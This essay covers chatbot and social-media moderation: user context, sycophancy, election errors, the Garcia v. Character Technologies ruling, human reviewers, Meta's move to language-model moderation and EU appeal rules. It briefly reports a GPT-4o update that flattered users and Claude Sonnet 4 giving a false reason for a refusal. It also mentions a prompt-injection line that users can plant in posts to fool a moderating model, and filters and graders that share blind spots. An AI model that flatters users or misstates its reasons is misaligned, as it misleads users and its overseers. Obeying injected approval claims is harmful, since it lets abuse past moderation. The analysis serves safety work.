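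Many chatbots also have a memory that carries information between conversations. Suppose the general assistant remembers that the user shares a flat with his brother and said last week that he wanted to hurt him. The user may be writing the scene to work off his anger, or imagining something he intends to do. The assistant should probably ask how things are at home before it writes anything. Memory can also mislead the assistant, since last week's remark could have been a line of dialogue, or the user's flatmate could have typed it.

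### Should every community have its own chatbot?

Leibo and colleagues would take this layering much further. They imagine a company that supplies a base model and remains responsible for basic safety and legal compliance. App makers and online communities would train their own copies to suit their members. Members could then keep correcting a copy by showing approval or disapproval, as they would with a newcomer. They argue that the alternative is a "lowest common denominator" model that fails to please any audience because it tries to please them all.

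The three products above support part of this argument. A user who opens a fiction tool has told the operator a lot about what she wants without revealing anything private. But the paper acknowledges that an extremist network could instruct its copy to deny the Holocaust, and that deciding when the base company should step in will be hard.

Leibo and colleagues suggest that competition would help, because a community that tolerates harmful discrimination is unlikely to attract many new users. But some people will join a community because of its prejudices. The subreddit r/The_Donald had about 790,000 subscribers when Reddit banned it for repeatedly breaking the site's rules, including those on hate.

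A chatbot that learns from its users' approval may learn to flatter them. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because the model had become far too agreeable. OpenAI said it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which may have made the problem worse. It also said that memory could sometimes increase flattery.

Leibo and colleagues worry that flattery could entrench prejudice. They retell the story of a man accused of a violent attack, who had begun by swapping racist memes with a friend as a joke. Each was trying to shock the other, but within six months the man apparently meant it. A companion chatbot, designed to build a lasting relationship with one user, could take the friend's place if it mirrored the user's jokes. Its maker would have a commercial reason to allow this, since customers like to be agreed with.

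They suggest a companion should object mildly, for example by mentioning that a joke could hurt someone. This seems right for a user who is still testing the chatbot's reaction, but it may do little for someone with settled views. In several experiments the paper cites, showing social media users opposing opinions either had no effect or made them more partisan.

### Testing the model or the product

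The same model can also give different answers depending on how a product is set up. McQue (2026), in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, reported for NPR on a test of seven chatbots, done for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good before the US midterm elections. In October, about 14% of the chatbots' answers on voting logistics were wrong or out of date, and about 6% contained errors that could mislead a voter, for example into missing a deadline. Claude did worst, with about one wrong or outdated answer in three, compared with one in ten for ChatGPT.

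Anthropic replied that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive, because part of the test used its developer interface instead of the consumer app. This objection is reasonable in principle, because registration deadlines change and a model that can't search the web has to rely on what it learned in training. In an earlier test by Anthropic, two of its models searched the web for 92% and 95% of questions about the midterms. A developer who doesn't give the model a search tool loses that protection.

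However, the nonprofit said it got comparable results on Claude's web interface, so the settings may explain little of the error rate. The settings also don't excuse errors that reach the public through other companies' products. In 2024, Meta called a similar test of its Llama 2 model "meaningless" because the testers had used a developer interface. Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?* pointed out that developers build apps on these interfaces, so voters may unknowingly be using the version it tested. It makes sense to test both the consumer app and a plain version of the model, and to publish the settings with the results.

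Timing matters as well as settings. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) found that elections or voting came up in about 0.5% of American conversations in its app during one week before mid-October. Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) reported more than 5% on Election Day. A wrong registration deadline that does no harm in March can keep someone from voting in October. Users seldom asked Claude to choose for them overall, but they were much more likely to want help deciding in obscure contests such as judicial races and ballot measures, where a voter may know too little to doubt the answer.

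### Harm that no single message contains

In 2019, the journalist Carlos Maza posted a compilation of insults about his sexuality and ethnicity from two years of videos by Steven Crowder, a comedian with millions of subscribers. YouTube reviewed the videos and decided that they were hurtful but didn't break its rules. A day later, after an outcry, it stopped Crowder from earning advertising money because of a pattern of behaviour. That December it changed its harassment policy to cover repeated behaviour across several videos or comments, even if no single one breaks the rules. Facebook made a similar change in 2021 for coordinated mass harassment of people at particular risk.

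Reviewers who see one post at a time are bound to miss this sort of abuse. "Thinking of you" is a kind message, but it is frightening when it is the hundredth from a stranger whom the recipient has asked to stop.

A chatbot can do harm in a similar way over a long conversation. Suppose it gives a harmful reply to one message in 1,000, which would look fairly good on a safety test. Someone who sends it 100 messages a day for 300 days will receive about 30 harmful replies. The number could be higher because safeguards can become less reliable as a conversation gets longer, as OpenAI acknowledged about its own in August 2025. Other harm may not show up in any single reply. If a chatbot warmly agrees with a lonely man every evening that his family doesn't understand him, it might never say anything a reviewer would flag.

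The user's circumstances matter even in a short exchange. A plan for losing weight may be sensible for most people and dangerous for someone recovering from an eating disorder. In *Challenges of Evaluating LLM Safety for User Welfare*, Kempermann and colleagues (2025) tested how much this affects safety ratings. They collected advice on health and money from GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro for users who were more or less vulnerable. Evaluators rated the same answers with and without information about the user. For highly vulnerable users, the average rating fell from 5 out of 7 (safe) to 3 (somewhat unsafe) when evaluators had that information.

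Kempermann and colleagues tested whether users could solve this problem by explaining their situation. They added the details that people said they would normally mention, but the answers did not become significantly safer. Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Personalized Safety in LLMs*, gave six models much fuller information and got a more hopeful result. Their benchmark has 14,000 scenarios in sensitive areas of life, and including the user's background raised safety scores by 43%. The two findings are compatible if people tend to leave out the facts that matter most. For example, a woman asking how to invest her savings may not think to mention that she is about to lose her job.

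Both studies used older models on scenarios that researchers had written, so the exact figures probably don't apply to today's chatbots. The studies are still a good reason to distrust a safety score from graders who know nothing about the user. Testers could show graders the same answer with descriptions of several different users, then report the worst rating as well as the average.

### Garcia v. Character Technologies

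In April 2023, when he was 14, Sewell Setzer III began using Character.AI, an app for talking to invented characters. He spent most of his time there with characters based on *Game of Thrones*. He became withdrawn and left his basketball team, and his therapist, who did not know about the app, blamed social media. He died by suicide in February 2024. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google.

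In his last exchange, Sewell asked the character what she would say if he could come home to her right now, and the chatbot told him to. On its own, the reply is affectionate and contains nothing a filter would normally look for. But according to the lawsuit, his earlier conversations had included sexual material and remarks about suicide, so anyone who had read them would have had good reason to be alarmed.

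In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida ruled on the companies' request to dismiss *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025). At that stage she had to treat Garcia's allegations as true, so she did not decide whether the chatbot caused Sewell's death.

In the order, Conway accepted that Character Technologies could defend its users' First Amendment right to receive speech, but she was "not prepared to hold" at this stage that the chatbot's output was speech. The company had compared its characters to those in video games, which the First Amendment protects. Conway replied that games are protected because they communicate ideas, and that the company had not explained why words strung together by a language model do the same.

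Conway allowed the product liability claims to proceed so far as they concerned defects in the app, such as its failure to check users' ages, its lack of a way to report problems and its characters' imitation of human mannerisms. Claims about the ideas expressed in the conversations did not qualify, because American courts generally do not treat ideas or words as products. She also held that Garcia had sufficiently alleged a duty of care, because the company had created a foreseeable risk that it could control.

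Conway did not decide whether the output was a product or whether it was protected speech, though people have often read the order as going further. A writer for Forum AI, for example, describes it as a ruling that the output was a product and not protected speech. Eric Goldman's *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* (2025), a law professor's critical commentary, stresses the words "at this stage". In *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, FIRE, a free-speech group, calls the First Amendment analysis cursory, and AEI's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025) argues that it was wrong. These critics have a point, since a person reading a chatbot's answer about an election receives ideas much as a newspaper reader does. But Garcia's claims about missing age checks don't depend on whether the output is protected speech, because a company could add age checks without changing what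 its characters say to adults.

Because the case settled in early 2026, no higher court will review the order. Legislators have moved faster than the courts. Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* reports that a California law requires chatbot operators to have a procedure for preventing suicidal content and to limit sexually explicit material shown to minors. In November 2025, Character.AI stopped letting under-18s have open-ended conversations with its characters.

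Conway's distinction is useful to developers whatever the law turns out to be. Changing a reply after something goes wrong would not have revealed that Sewell was 14, or alerted anyone that he had been talking to the app for months.

### How much should a chatbot know?

To protect someone like Sewell, a company has to learn about him, and the most useful facts are often the most private. Leibo and colleagues distinguish harmless context, such as the day's news or the kind of app, from sensitive details, such as the user's age, race or gender. They recommend starting with harmless context because sensitive data can leak and can lead a model to discriminate. They also hope that specialised apps will make much of this data unnecessary, since people will sort themselves by choosing an app.

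That works well for comedy but badly for vulnerable users, because depressed teenagers don't choose apps labelled as being for them. Sewell, for example, chose to talk to a chatbot playing a fantasy queen.

Age is the most obvious thing to check, but checking it affects adults too. In January 2026, OpenAI began estimating ChatGPT users' ages from their behaviour and account details, and it lets adults correct a mistake by proving their age. Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 users are under 18, and that such a system identifies 90 of them but also misclassifies 5% of the adults. It will miss 10 minors and restrict 45 adults along with the other 90 minors. A third of the restricted users will therefore be adults who have to provide a selfie or an identity document to get the full service back. That burden may be acceptable for a companion app with sexual content, but it is excessive for an app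 that converts recipes.

Memory raises a harder problem, because a company can use what it learns about people to keep them talking. The lawsuit alleged that Character Technologies used Sewell's data to hold his attention and collect more data, and Conway let a claim based partly on that allegation go ahead. In Senate testimony, Garcia (2025) objected to chatbot memory that "captures a psychiatric profile of our kids". The same profile could help a chatbot detect that a child is in danger, so what a company may use it for matters as much as whether it exists. A company could bar its engagement and advertising teams from using any data it stores for safety.

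The chatbot can often ask the user for the context it needs. Wu and colleagues built a system that selects which facts about a user to ask for. It improved safety scores by up to 32% while asking fewer than three questions on average. The man who wants the stabbing scene can say it's for a story, and the chatbot doesn't have to remember his answer the next day. He could be lying, but a stored profile could also be wrong.

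Asking works less well for danger that builds up over months. A company could keep a short note that a user has talked about suicide, without storing what he said, and delete it after a while. If he can see the note, he may stop confiding in the chatbot, and if he can erase it, he can remove the protection. For an adult, it seems right to accept that risk and let him erase it. The case for keeping the note is much stronger for a 14-year-old, though a child who knows that an adult might read it may move to an app that keeps no notes.

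## Dividing the work between automated systems and people

Anyone who reads that a 14-year-old has talked about suicide needs time to think and some training in what to do next. Social media companies pay many thousands of people to read disturbing material but seldom give them that time or training.

On a large platform, classifiers handle most posts, contracted reviewers decide the cases where the classifiers' confidence is low, and a smaller group of specialists handles the cases reviewers escalate. The reviewers are supposed to supply what the software lacks, such as the knowledge that a word is an insult in one town and a greeting in the next.

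### Twenty-nine seconds a post

Blackwell writes that a typical reviewer works for an outsourcing company in a low-wage country and judges hundreds of posts a day against complicated rules that often change. A reviewer who judges 1,000 items in an eight-hour shift, the top of the range that Elswah and colleagues found, has 29 seconds for each if she takes no breaks. An Ecuadorean reviewer would know that "cholo" can be friendly, but she could hardly find out in 29 seconds whether the two men in a post were friends.

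Outsourcing also cuts reviewers off from the people who write the rules. Blackwell describes reviewers' performance standards as unrealistic. A reviewer who is marked down for departing from the expected answer has little reason to point out that the answer is wrong in her country.

Other people in the field gave their views on this in Blackwell's workshops, held over Zoom in June and July 2022. The 33 participants had 230 years of experience between them, mostly as company staff or researchers. In groups of four to seven, they listed the obstacles to good moderation, mapped how the system worked and then redrew the map without limits on money or technology. They described companies that put growth ahead of safety, relied too heavily on outsourced labour and left workers isolated from their closest colleagues. Burnout was chronic and people often quit, so companies presumably lost what those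 workers had learned.

Blackwell, who has worked at Meta and Twitter, first approached industry staff she already knew, and she notes that the study is missing workers in the most precarious jobs. Some evidence about those workers comes from a lawsuit in Kenya. More than 140 former Facebook moderators who are suing Meta and its contractor have been diagnosed with post-traumatic stress disorder, according to medical reports that became public in December 2024. People who sue are more likely to be ill than their colleagues, so this does not give a rate for the whole workforce. But distress probably affects decisions as well as health, because someone who dreads the next picture will look at it as briefly as possible and may not read the caption.

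Chatbot companies have used the same kind of labour. RMIT's *The Repost* (2026) cites a 2023 *Time* investigation, which found that Kenyan contractors earned less than $2 an hour labelling some of the most extreme material used to train an earlier ChatGPT model. Companies increasingly want specialists, including annotators with doctorates. In February 2026, Meta abruptly ended a contract, and more than 1,000 Kenyan annotators lost their jobs.

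### Meta gives reviews to language models

In 2025, Meta started with the easy cases, using language models to remove posts from the review queue when it was sure they broke no rule, according to EMARKETER's *Meta’s content moderation pullback cuts takedown errors, removals* (2025). This saves reviewers' time, but a mistake can mean that nobody reads a report from someone who really was threatened. That spring, Meta also said it was beginning to see language models outperform people in some policy areas, according to the American radio station WYSU (2025).

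In March 2026, Meta (2026) announced that over the next few years it would use more advanced AI across its apps, wherever the AI consistently did better than existing methods. It would rely less on outside companies, which include Accenture, according to Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026). People would still make the riskiest decisions, such as those about appeals against disabled accounts and reports to the police.

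| Task | Result that Meta reported |
|---|---|
| Stopping scammers who ask for login details | Caught 5,000 attempts a day that no review team had caught |
| Finding fake celebrity accounts | Cut user reports about the most impersonated celebrities by over 80% |
| Finding adult sexual solicitation | Caught twice as many violations as people did, with over 60% fewer mistakes |
| Finding adverts with scams and other serious violations | Cut views of them by 7% |

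Most of these tasks involve fraud, where the useful clues are often technical. In one example, the AI detected a login from a new place, a password change and a profile edit, which each look harmless alone. None of the figures covers hate speech, bullying or incitement, the areas where Facebook had relied most on people. A good language model would probably interpret the caption on the wampum post correctly, but the detection of a fake sports shop is not evidence of that ability.

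Meta also says the new systems cover languages spoken by 98% of people online, up from about 80 languages, and can follow regional slang and code words. It says it compares each system's decisions with those of its most experienced reviewers before using it. But neither account gives error rates by language, so outsiders can't tell how well the systems work in a covered language such as Quechua.

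The best-known figures for how much human work Meta has replaced come from a *Financial Times* report of June 2026. 凤凰网科技's *Meta被曝使用AI取代人工审核员 大模型已接管50%请求* (2026), a Chinese account of that report, says the report relied on four people familiar with the matter. They said language models had taken over about half of the requests for human review that year, and that human review of certain types of content might fall by more than 90%.

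Other outlets made these figures sound broader when they repeated them. OECD's *Meta Replaces Human Content Moderators with AI, Raising Rights Concerns* (2026), an AI-written summary of other outlets' articles, says Meta aims to automate more than 90% of moderation by late 2026, without mentioning that the target covers only some content. The 50% figure is also easy to misread, because it is a share of the work people were still doing. If software had been making 80 of every 100 decisions and then took on half of the remaining 20, it would now make 90.

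heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026) adds that, according to the informants, Meta mainly wants to save billions of dollars to help pay for its AI investments. Meta denies this and says that it wants better moderation. The 13% cut in errors that it reports is a real but modest improvement. If people got 100 of every 1,000 decisions wrong, the models would get 87 wrong. Some employees complained that Meta was moving too fast and lacked adequate measures of performance, which Meta also rejects.

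Meta's motive for automating moderation matters for the reviewers who remain. Halving the number of posts they review could give them almost a minute for each one instead of 29 seconds, but only if Meta kept the same number of reviewers.

### What the Oversight Board wants to know

Aswad, Carozza and colleagues, the Oversight Board's co-chairs, welcomed the plan with reservations in *Meta’s Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*. They hope that better AI will remove acceptable speech less often, explain decisions more clearly, work better in low-resource languages and spare people from some of the worst material. They warn that AI still struggles with sarcasm, humour and coded language, and may not keep up with a fast-moving crisis. They want Meta to publish its test results, including how the models perform in different cultures and conflict zones.

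On 1 October 2026, the Oversight Board opened a study of language models as moderators. According to its announcement, *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026), the Board has early, confidential access to Meta's system and plans to publish guidance for the whole industry. In the announcement, the Board asks the public how companies should route cases to human reviewers and audit the models, but it reports no results. Confidential access should let the Board see failures that Meta would not show to outsiders, but other researchers will find it hard to check the Board's conclusions unless Meta also releases some of the data.

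### Giving a model the rulebook

Suppose a platform wants to allow racist slogans when users quote them to condemn them, as the woman in Dublin did. To teach an ordinary classifier this rule, the company writes guidelines, annotators use them to label thousands of posts, and engineers train the classifier on those labels. If the company later changes the rule, many of the old labels are wrong.

With a language model, the company can put the rule and the post in a prompt and ask whether the post breaks the rule. It may also include a few examples of acceptable and unacceptable posts. To change the rule, the company edits the prompt. *Policy-as-Prompt* (Palla, Redondo García and colleagues, 2025), a paper by researchers at Spotify, examines this method and its problems.

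Putting moderation rules in a model's prompt, instead of training the model on human labels, removes a safeguard against individual mistakes. If one annotator in 50 misunderstands the exception for quotations, the other 49 mostly cancel out her mistakes in the training data. An ambiguous sentence in a prompt can affect every decision, and there is no large set of labels to correct it. Palla and colleagues also cite studies in which reformatting paragraphs as bullet points or changing capitalization or spacing affected models' performance. A company can check for this by testing the model on the same posts with the rule formatted in several ways.

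Long prompts can also make a model less reliable. Willner thought a busy reviewer could use only five or six pages of rules. A language model can process hundreds, but the studies found that performance could drop well before a prompt reached the model's limit, or when the relevant passage was moved to a different part of the prompt. Most of these studies used models that companies have since replaced, and newer ones probably perform better. Even so, the company should test whether the model applies an exception on page 70 as reliably as a rule on page 1.

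Such tests require posts that people have already judged correctly, so people still have to judge posts, though perhaps thousands instead of millions. They also have to keep judging new ones. heise online reports that Meta trained its models partly on human reviewers' past decisions on appeals. Those decisions can't teach a model about an insult that someone invents later, and some were wrong, as when a second reviewer rejected the wampum artist's appeal.

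Neumann, Turk and colleagues (2026), in *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT*, argue that giving a model moderation rules is less like writing law than it appears. The model's developer has already given it other instructions, which usually take priority over the platform's. If a platform tells a model to allow slurs in rap lyrics, for example, the model's training may make it less likely to comply. Users can also put instructions to the model in their posts, such as a line at the end claiming that a moderator has approved the text.

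They worry most about communities that moderate themselves. The volunteers at r/AskHistorians learn what their members need partly by removing bad answers and arguing over borderline ones. If a model did this work, the volunteers would gradually lose that knowledge and might start rewording their rules to suit the model instead of their members.

Neumann and colleagues conclude that language models should only assist human decisions, because a model can't take responsibility for what it does. This seems too strict for spam or obvious scams. A company can take responsibility for the decisions its software makes, as it should for those its contractors make. A person who approves 1,000 of a model's suggestions a day also adds little accountability. Their argument about lost knowledge is stronger, because it gives communities a reason to keep deciding some cases themselves even when the model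 would do just as well.

### Models disagree, and some know when they are unsure

Different models can make different decisions under the same written policy. Neil Fasching and Yphtach Lelkes (2025) ran more than 1.3 million artificial sentences through seven systems, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Google's Perspective. The systems often gave identical sentences very different hate speech scores, and they disagreed more about some target groups than others. A platform that changes its supplier may therefore unintentionally change which groups it protects. According to heise online, Meta told staff this year to switch from Google's Gemini to its own model, Muse Spark. It would be useful to know how many decisions changed.

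Systems can also share weaknesses. For *Lost in Moderation* (2025), David Hartmann and colleagues sent about five million queries to five commercial moderation services, from OpenAI, Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Jigsaw. All of them missed too much coded hatred and flagged too much counter-speech and too many reclaimed slurs. They often treated the mere mention of a group, such as "black", as a sign of hate. HateCheck had found much the same failures about four years earlier.

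Past decisions may help where written rules fall short. Mazzoni and Failla (2026), in *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation*, tested Jev and Laya, two models that read ordinary text but return a choice or a probability instead of prose. They used five sets of test posts, including one based on the rules of individual subreddits and another of about 3,300 sentences based on 41 categories in Facebook's hate speech policy. In some conditions, they gave the models the five most similar past cases and their outcomes.

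Jev matched or beat specialised systems in several of the tests, and generally got better at picking the right rule when it also had past cases. Laya often just flagged more or fewer posts, without getting better at telling good ones from bad. A company should therefore check that adding past cases improves a model's judgement, since a change in the number of removals can look like progress.

Mazzoni and Failla also examined whether the models' confidence scores could help decide which posts people should review. Suppose a model classifies 100,000 posts, gets 10,000 wrong, and reviewers have time to check the 20,000 with the lowest confidence scores. If the scores are unrelated to accuracy, those 20,000 posts will contain about 2,000 of the errors. If the model is wrong about 35% of them, reviewers will see 7,000 errors. Jev's scores were useful for this in several tests, though they did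 not always match its accuracy. Laya's were less useful. Confidence scores can't help reviewers find errors made with high confidence, so reviewers should also check some posts at random.

### When the writer, the filter and the grader are alike

A chatbot company may use one model to write an answer, another to filter it and a third to grade a sample of answers later. If all three are versions of the same model, they may make the same mistakes.

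Suppose a chatbot gives a million answers, of which 10,000 are harmful, and a filter catches 90% of those. The other 1,000 reach users. The company then uses a grader, which also recognises 90% of harmful answers, to check everything that got through.

| | Grader's mistakes are unrelated to the filter's | Grader has the same blind spots as the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers that reach users | 1,000 | 1,000 |
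| Harmful answers that the grader finds | 900 | 0 |
| What the company concludes | The filter needs work | The filter is perfect |

The filter and grader are equally accurate in both columns, but in the second the company doesn't know that anything is wrong. The filter may also be less than 90% accurate on the chatbot's own mistakes. If the chatbot uses "madoadoa" carelessly because its model hasn't learned that the word can be an insult, a filter built on the same model will probably miss it too.

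Real systems are likely to fall somewhere between the two columns. Elliot Kim and colleagues (2025) compared the errors of more than 350 language models. On one set of test questions, when two models both got an answer wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. The more accurate models tended to make especially similar errors, even when different companies had built them. This suggests that buying a filter from a rival company will help less than one might expect, though the study did not test moderation decisions.

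Platforms may soon have this problem too. People label the samples used to calculate Meta's *precision metric*, and sometimes two people label each sample and a third settles disagreements. But Meta has said it is starting to use AI to help measure prevalence. If neither the enforcement system nor the measuring system recognises a new code word, posts using it will stay up and Meta will count them as acceptable.

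Human reviewers also share blind spots. Both people who reviewed the wampum post made the same error. But the five who reviewed the reclaimed Arabic words kept reversing one another, which strongly suggested that the case was hard. A single model may give the same wrong answer every time, so there would be no disagreement to serve as a warning. A company could recover some of that warning by running two differently built models and sending the cases where they disagree to a person.

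It also needs people to grade a random sample of answers, including ones that no system has flagged. In the example above, about one answer in 1,000 is harmful but gets past the filter, so people would have to read roughly 3,000 random answers to have a 95% chance of finding at least one. Since real conversations are private, the company could use conversations from users who have agreed to this, along with test prompts that people write. The prompts should include recent slang, which all the company's models may have missed for the same reason.

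### Which cases should reach a person

A platform can hide a doubtful post until a reviewer has looked at it. But a chatbot's user expects an answer within seconds, so a person can rarely decide the answer. The company can instead pass a doubtful request to a slower, more capable model and have people deal with what happens afterwards.

Human reviewers can read only a small share of worrying conversations. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users, so that was at least 1.2 million people a week. If a trained person spent ten minutes on each of them, the work would take 200,000 hours a week, or 5,000 full-time staff. The chatbot therefore has to respond well to most of these users without human help.

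OpenAI already sends some conversations to human reviewers. It said in August 2025 that a small team reviews cases in which users seem to be planning to harm others, and can ban accounts and refer imminent threats to the police. At the time, it did not refer self-harm cases to the police, citing users' privacy. That distinction is sensible because an unexpected visit from armed officers can endanger a suicidal person.

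Human reviewers can help most when a mistake would be serious and there is still time to change the outcome, or when one decision will settle many similar cases. A company could divide the work roughly as follows.

| Case | What the chatbot does at once | Who takes over, and how soon |
|---|---|---|
| A user describes a plan to attack a named person | Refuses to help and tries to calm the user | An investigator who knows the local law, within an hour |
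| A child seems to be in immediate danger | Gives crisis contacts and keeps talking | Someone with clinical training, within minutes |
| The system wants to close an account permanently | Limits the dangerous use | A trained reviewer, before the closure becomes permanent |
| Two models disagree about a slur or a new phrase | Explains what it knows and asks what the user means | A native speaker, within a few days, who also updates the tests |
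| Refusals suddenly double in one country | Carries on | Engineers and policy staff on call, who can reverse a recent change within minutes |
| A user gets an ordinary refusal | Explains and offers an alternative | Nobody, unless the user complains or the case falls into a random sample |

The times are suggestions, and a small company could not meet all of them. A company that can't staff the second row at night should not imply that a person is watching. The first two rows also need a high threshold, because users will stop confiding in a chatbot if they think strangers routinely read what they say. For example, a novelist's murder scene should not reach an investigator just because it names the victim.

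Sending a case to a person is not enough, as the wampum post showed. The reviewer needs the earlier conversation, time to read it, and someone to ask about phrases she doesn't know. She should also record her reasons, which Meta's Arabic reviewers did not do, and be able to tell the people who write the rules when a rule has produced a bad result. At 20 minutes a case, she would handle about 24 a day, while some moderators now handle 1,000.

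If software takes all the mild cases, a much larger share of those left for people will involve threats, abuse and despair, so the reviewers' work could become more distressing. Meta says its AI will take over repetitive reviews of graphic content, which should help, but a chatbot company can't hand its most serious conversations to software in the same way. The people who read them will need shorter shifts and good psychological care, and the company should subtract the cost of both from the savings it expects from automation.

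## Giving reasons, hearing appeals and allowing outside checks

A well-trained reviewer with 20 minutes for each case will still make mistakes, and she may never find out about them unless the people affected can object. Facebook did not let users appeal the removal of individual posts until April 2018. That year, a group of academics and campaigners published the Santa Clara Principles, which asked platforms to release figures on removals, tell users which rule they had broken, and let them appeal to someone who had not made the original decision.

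Giving reasons also seems to prevent later violations. Shagun Jhaver and colleagues (2019) analysed 32 million Reddit posts and found that users who got an explanation for a removal were less likely to have later posts removed. Explanations from bots worked about as well as those from human moderators. Moderators chose when to explain a removal, so the explanations may not have caused the improvement, but providing them takes very little effort.

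### What European law requires

The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA), which has applied in full since February 2024, made these procedures compulsory. If Facebook removed the photograph of the racist slogan in Dublin, the following duties would apply.

| Duty | What it means in this case |
|---|---|
| Reasons | Facebook has to tell the woman which rule or law it relied on, what facts it considered, whether it used software and how she can challenge the decision |
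| Internal appeal | She has at least six months to complain for free, and software alone may not decide the complaint |
| Out-of-court review | She can go to an independent body that a national regulator has certified, though its decision does not bind Facebook |
| Published statistics | Facebook has to report its removals, appeals and reversals, and estimate its software's error rate |
| Risk assessment | Facebook has to assess each year what harm its service may cause, and reduce it |
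| Audit | An independent auditor checks Facebook's compliance each year |
| Researcher access | Approved researchers can request internal data to study those risks |

The last three duties apply only to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The European Commission supervises these services and can fine them up to 6% of their worldwide turnover.

A right of appeal is of little use if the form doesn't let users explain why a decision was wrong. In October 2025, the Commission preliminarily found that Facebook and Instagram did not appear to let users add explanations or evidence to an appeal. With such a form, the woman could have requested a review but not pointed out that her caption condemned the slogan.

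Out-of-court bodies handle very few disputes. In the first half of 2025, according to the Commission, they reviewed just over 1,800 about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of those they closed. Facebook alone restored more than 400 times as many EU posts after internal appeals in the same period. The 52% probably overstates how often platforms are wrong, because people who pursue a dispute this far tend to have strong cases, and one of these bodies, Appeals Centre Europe, decides for the user by default if the platform fails to provide the post. Even so, internal appeals evidently leave many mistakes uncorrected.

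### The Oversight Board's record

The Oversight Board hears even fewer cases. It received nearly 400,000 appeals in 2023 and issued just over 50 decisions, or roughly one for every 8,000 appeals. Meta must follow the board's rulings on individual posts but can reject its wider recommendations, so the board's influence depends largely on whether Meta adopts those recommendations.

Turner (2026), in Meta's own *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board*, reports that Meta had responded to 326 recommendations by the end of 2025, though responding does not always mean agreeing. The Board said in December 2025 that Meta had carried out 75% of its more than 300 recommendations. That is a respectable share, but the figure counts a clearer notice to users the same as the end of the "shaheed" ban. Some of the small changes have still been useful. Turner reports that after the Board's advice on telling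 users when a government's report had led to a removal, notification rates rose over a year by 9% on Facebook and 16% on Instagram.

Meta put $130 million into a trust for the Oversight Board in 2019 and promised another $150 million in 2022. The trust makes it hard for Meta to punish the Board for one unwelcome ruling, but the Board still depends on Meta for money in the long run. The Board also can't stop Meta from changing the company's rules. When Meta loosened its hate speech policy in January 2025, the Board could only complain afterwards that the company had acted hastily. The Board took five years to begin its first review of how Meta disables accounts, even though losing an account can matter far more to a user than losing a post.

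Carozza and Nossel, who sit on Meta's Oversight Board, credit Meta with being the only social media company to accept meaningful outside oversight. They have an obvious interest in saying so, but no large rival has given an outside body similar power over its decisions.

### Checks that companies could withdraw

For years, platforms mainly reported how many posts they had removed. Those counts, like YouTube's totals for 2020, didn't show how many of the removals were correct. The DSA produces much more data, including a public database of the reasons platforms give for their decisions. But Amaury Trujillo and colleagues examined 353 million entries from the database's first 100 days and found that a considerable share were inconsistent.

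Review speed can also be a misleading measure, because a reviewer can meet a deadline by making a quick wrong decision. In May 2026, X promised Ofcom, the UK's online safety regulator, that it would review suspected illegal terrorist and hate content within 24 hours on average, and 85% of it within 48 hours of a user's report, according to News4JAX's *UK media regulator says X promises to crack down* (2026). X's first quarterly report showed faster reviews, but Ofcom still had concerns about how effectively X took down illegal content (Telecompaper's *Ofcom updates on X content monitoring and Grok investigation*).

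Outsiders need data to check moderation decisions, and platforms have restricted access to much of it. Twitter ended free access to its data for most researchers in 2023. In August 2024, less than three months before the US presidential election, Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool that showed researchers and journalists which public posts were spreading. Meta offers a replacement, the Meta Content Library, and says it expanded access in late 2025, but most news organisations can't use it.

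Companies can easily dissolve their advisory bodies. When Elon Musk bought Twitter, he announced a new moderation council, then dissolved the company's existing council two months later. OpenAI has since set up a council on mental health, whose advice is not binding. Carozza and Nossel point out that all but one of its members, a Briton, were based in North America, though people use OpenAI's products in more than 150 countries.

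Napoli and Adi (2025), in *On moving fast and breaking things.. again*, identify three missteps in the governance of social media that they expect to matter for generative AI: making innovation the guiding principle, relying on companies to regulate themselves, and having no dedicated regulator. CrowdTangle and Twitter's council are good evidence that self-regulation was a misstep, because a company can usually cancel a check it volunteered. A regulator can make cancellation expensive. Pingen (2026) reports in *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision* that the European Commission fined X that amount in December 2025, partly because X gave researchers too little access to data. It is harder to judge from this history whether making innovation the guiding principle was a misstep, since strict rules can also delay products that help people.

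### Who could appeal against a chatbot's answer?

A removed post stays down until someone restores it, but a chatbot user can rephrase a refused question in seconds. The woman in Dublin might add that she wants to explain the slogan to her daughter. She doesn't need an appeal unless the chatbot still refuses, and by then a ruling the following week will be too late for her, though it could help others who ask the same question.

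Suppose a chatbot answers a billion messages a day and wrongly refuses one in 1,000, and one in 100 of those users complains. The company would get 10,000 complaints a day and, at 20 minutes each, would need more than 400 reviewers to handle them. It would do better to have software group similar complaints and a person decide a few from each group. One decision about questions on the meaning of "zamel" could then change hundreds of later answers.

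Users need to know why a chatbot refused before they can complain usefully. A filter can report which rule it applied, but a model that refuses because of its training may give a false reason, as Claude Sonnet 4 did over the Erdogan flyer. The company's software could at least tell the user whether a filter blocked the answer or the model declined, and whether to complain to the developer or to the business that built the product.

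It's much harder to help someone who was not in the conversation. In 2023, ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that Mark Walters, an American radio host, had been accused of embezzling from a gun rights group. Walters could sue because the journalist checked the story and Walters heard about it. But in May 2025 a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI, partly because the journalist had not believed the claim. If a landlord gets a similar answer about a prospective tenant and believes it, the tenant may learn only that the flat has gone to somebody else.

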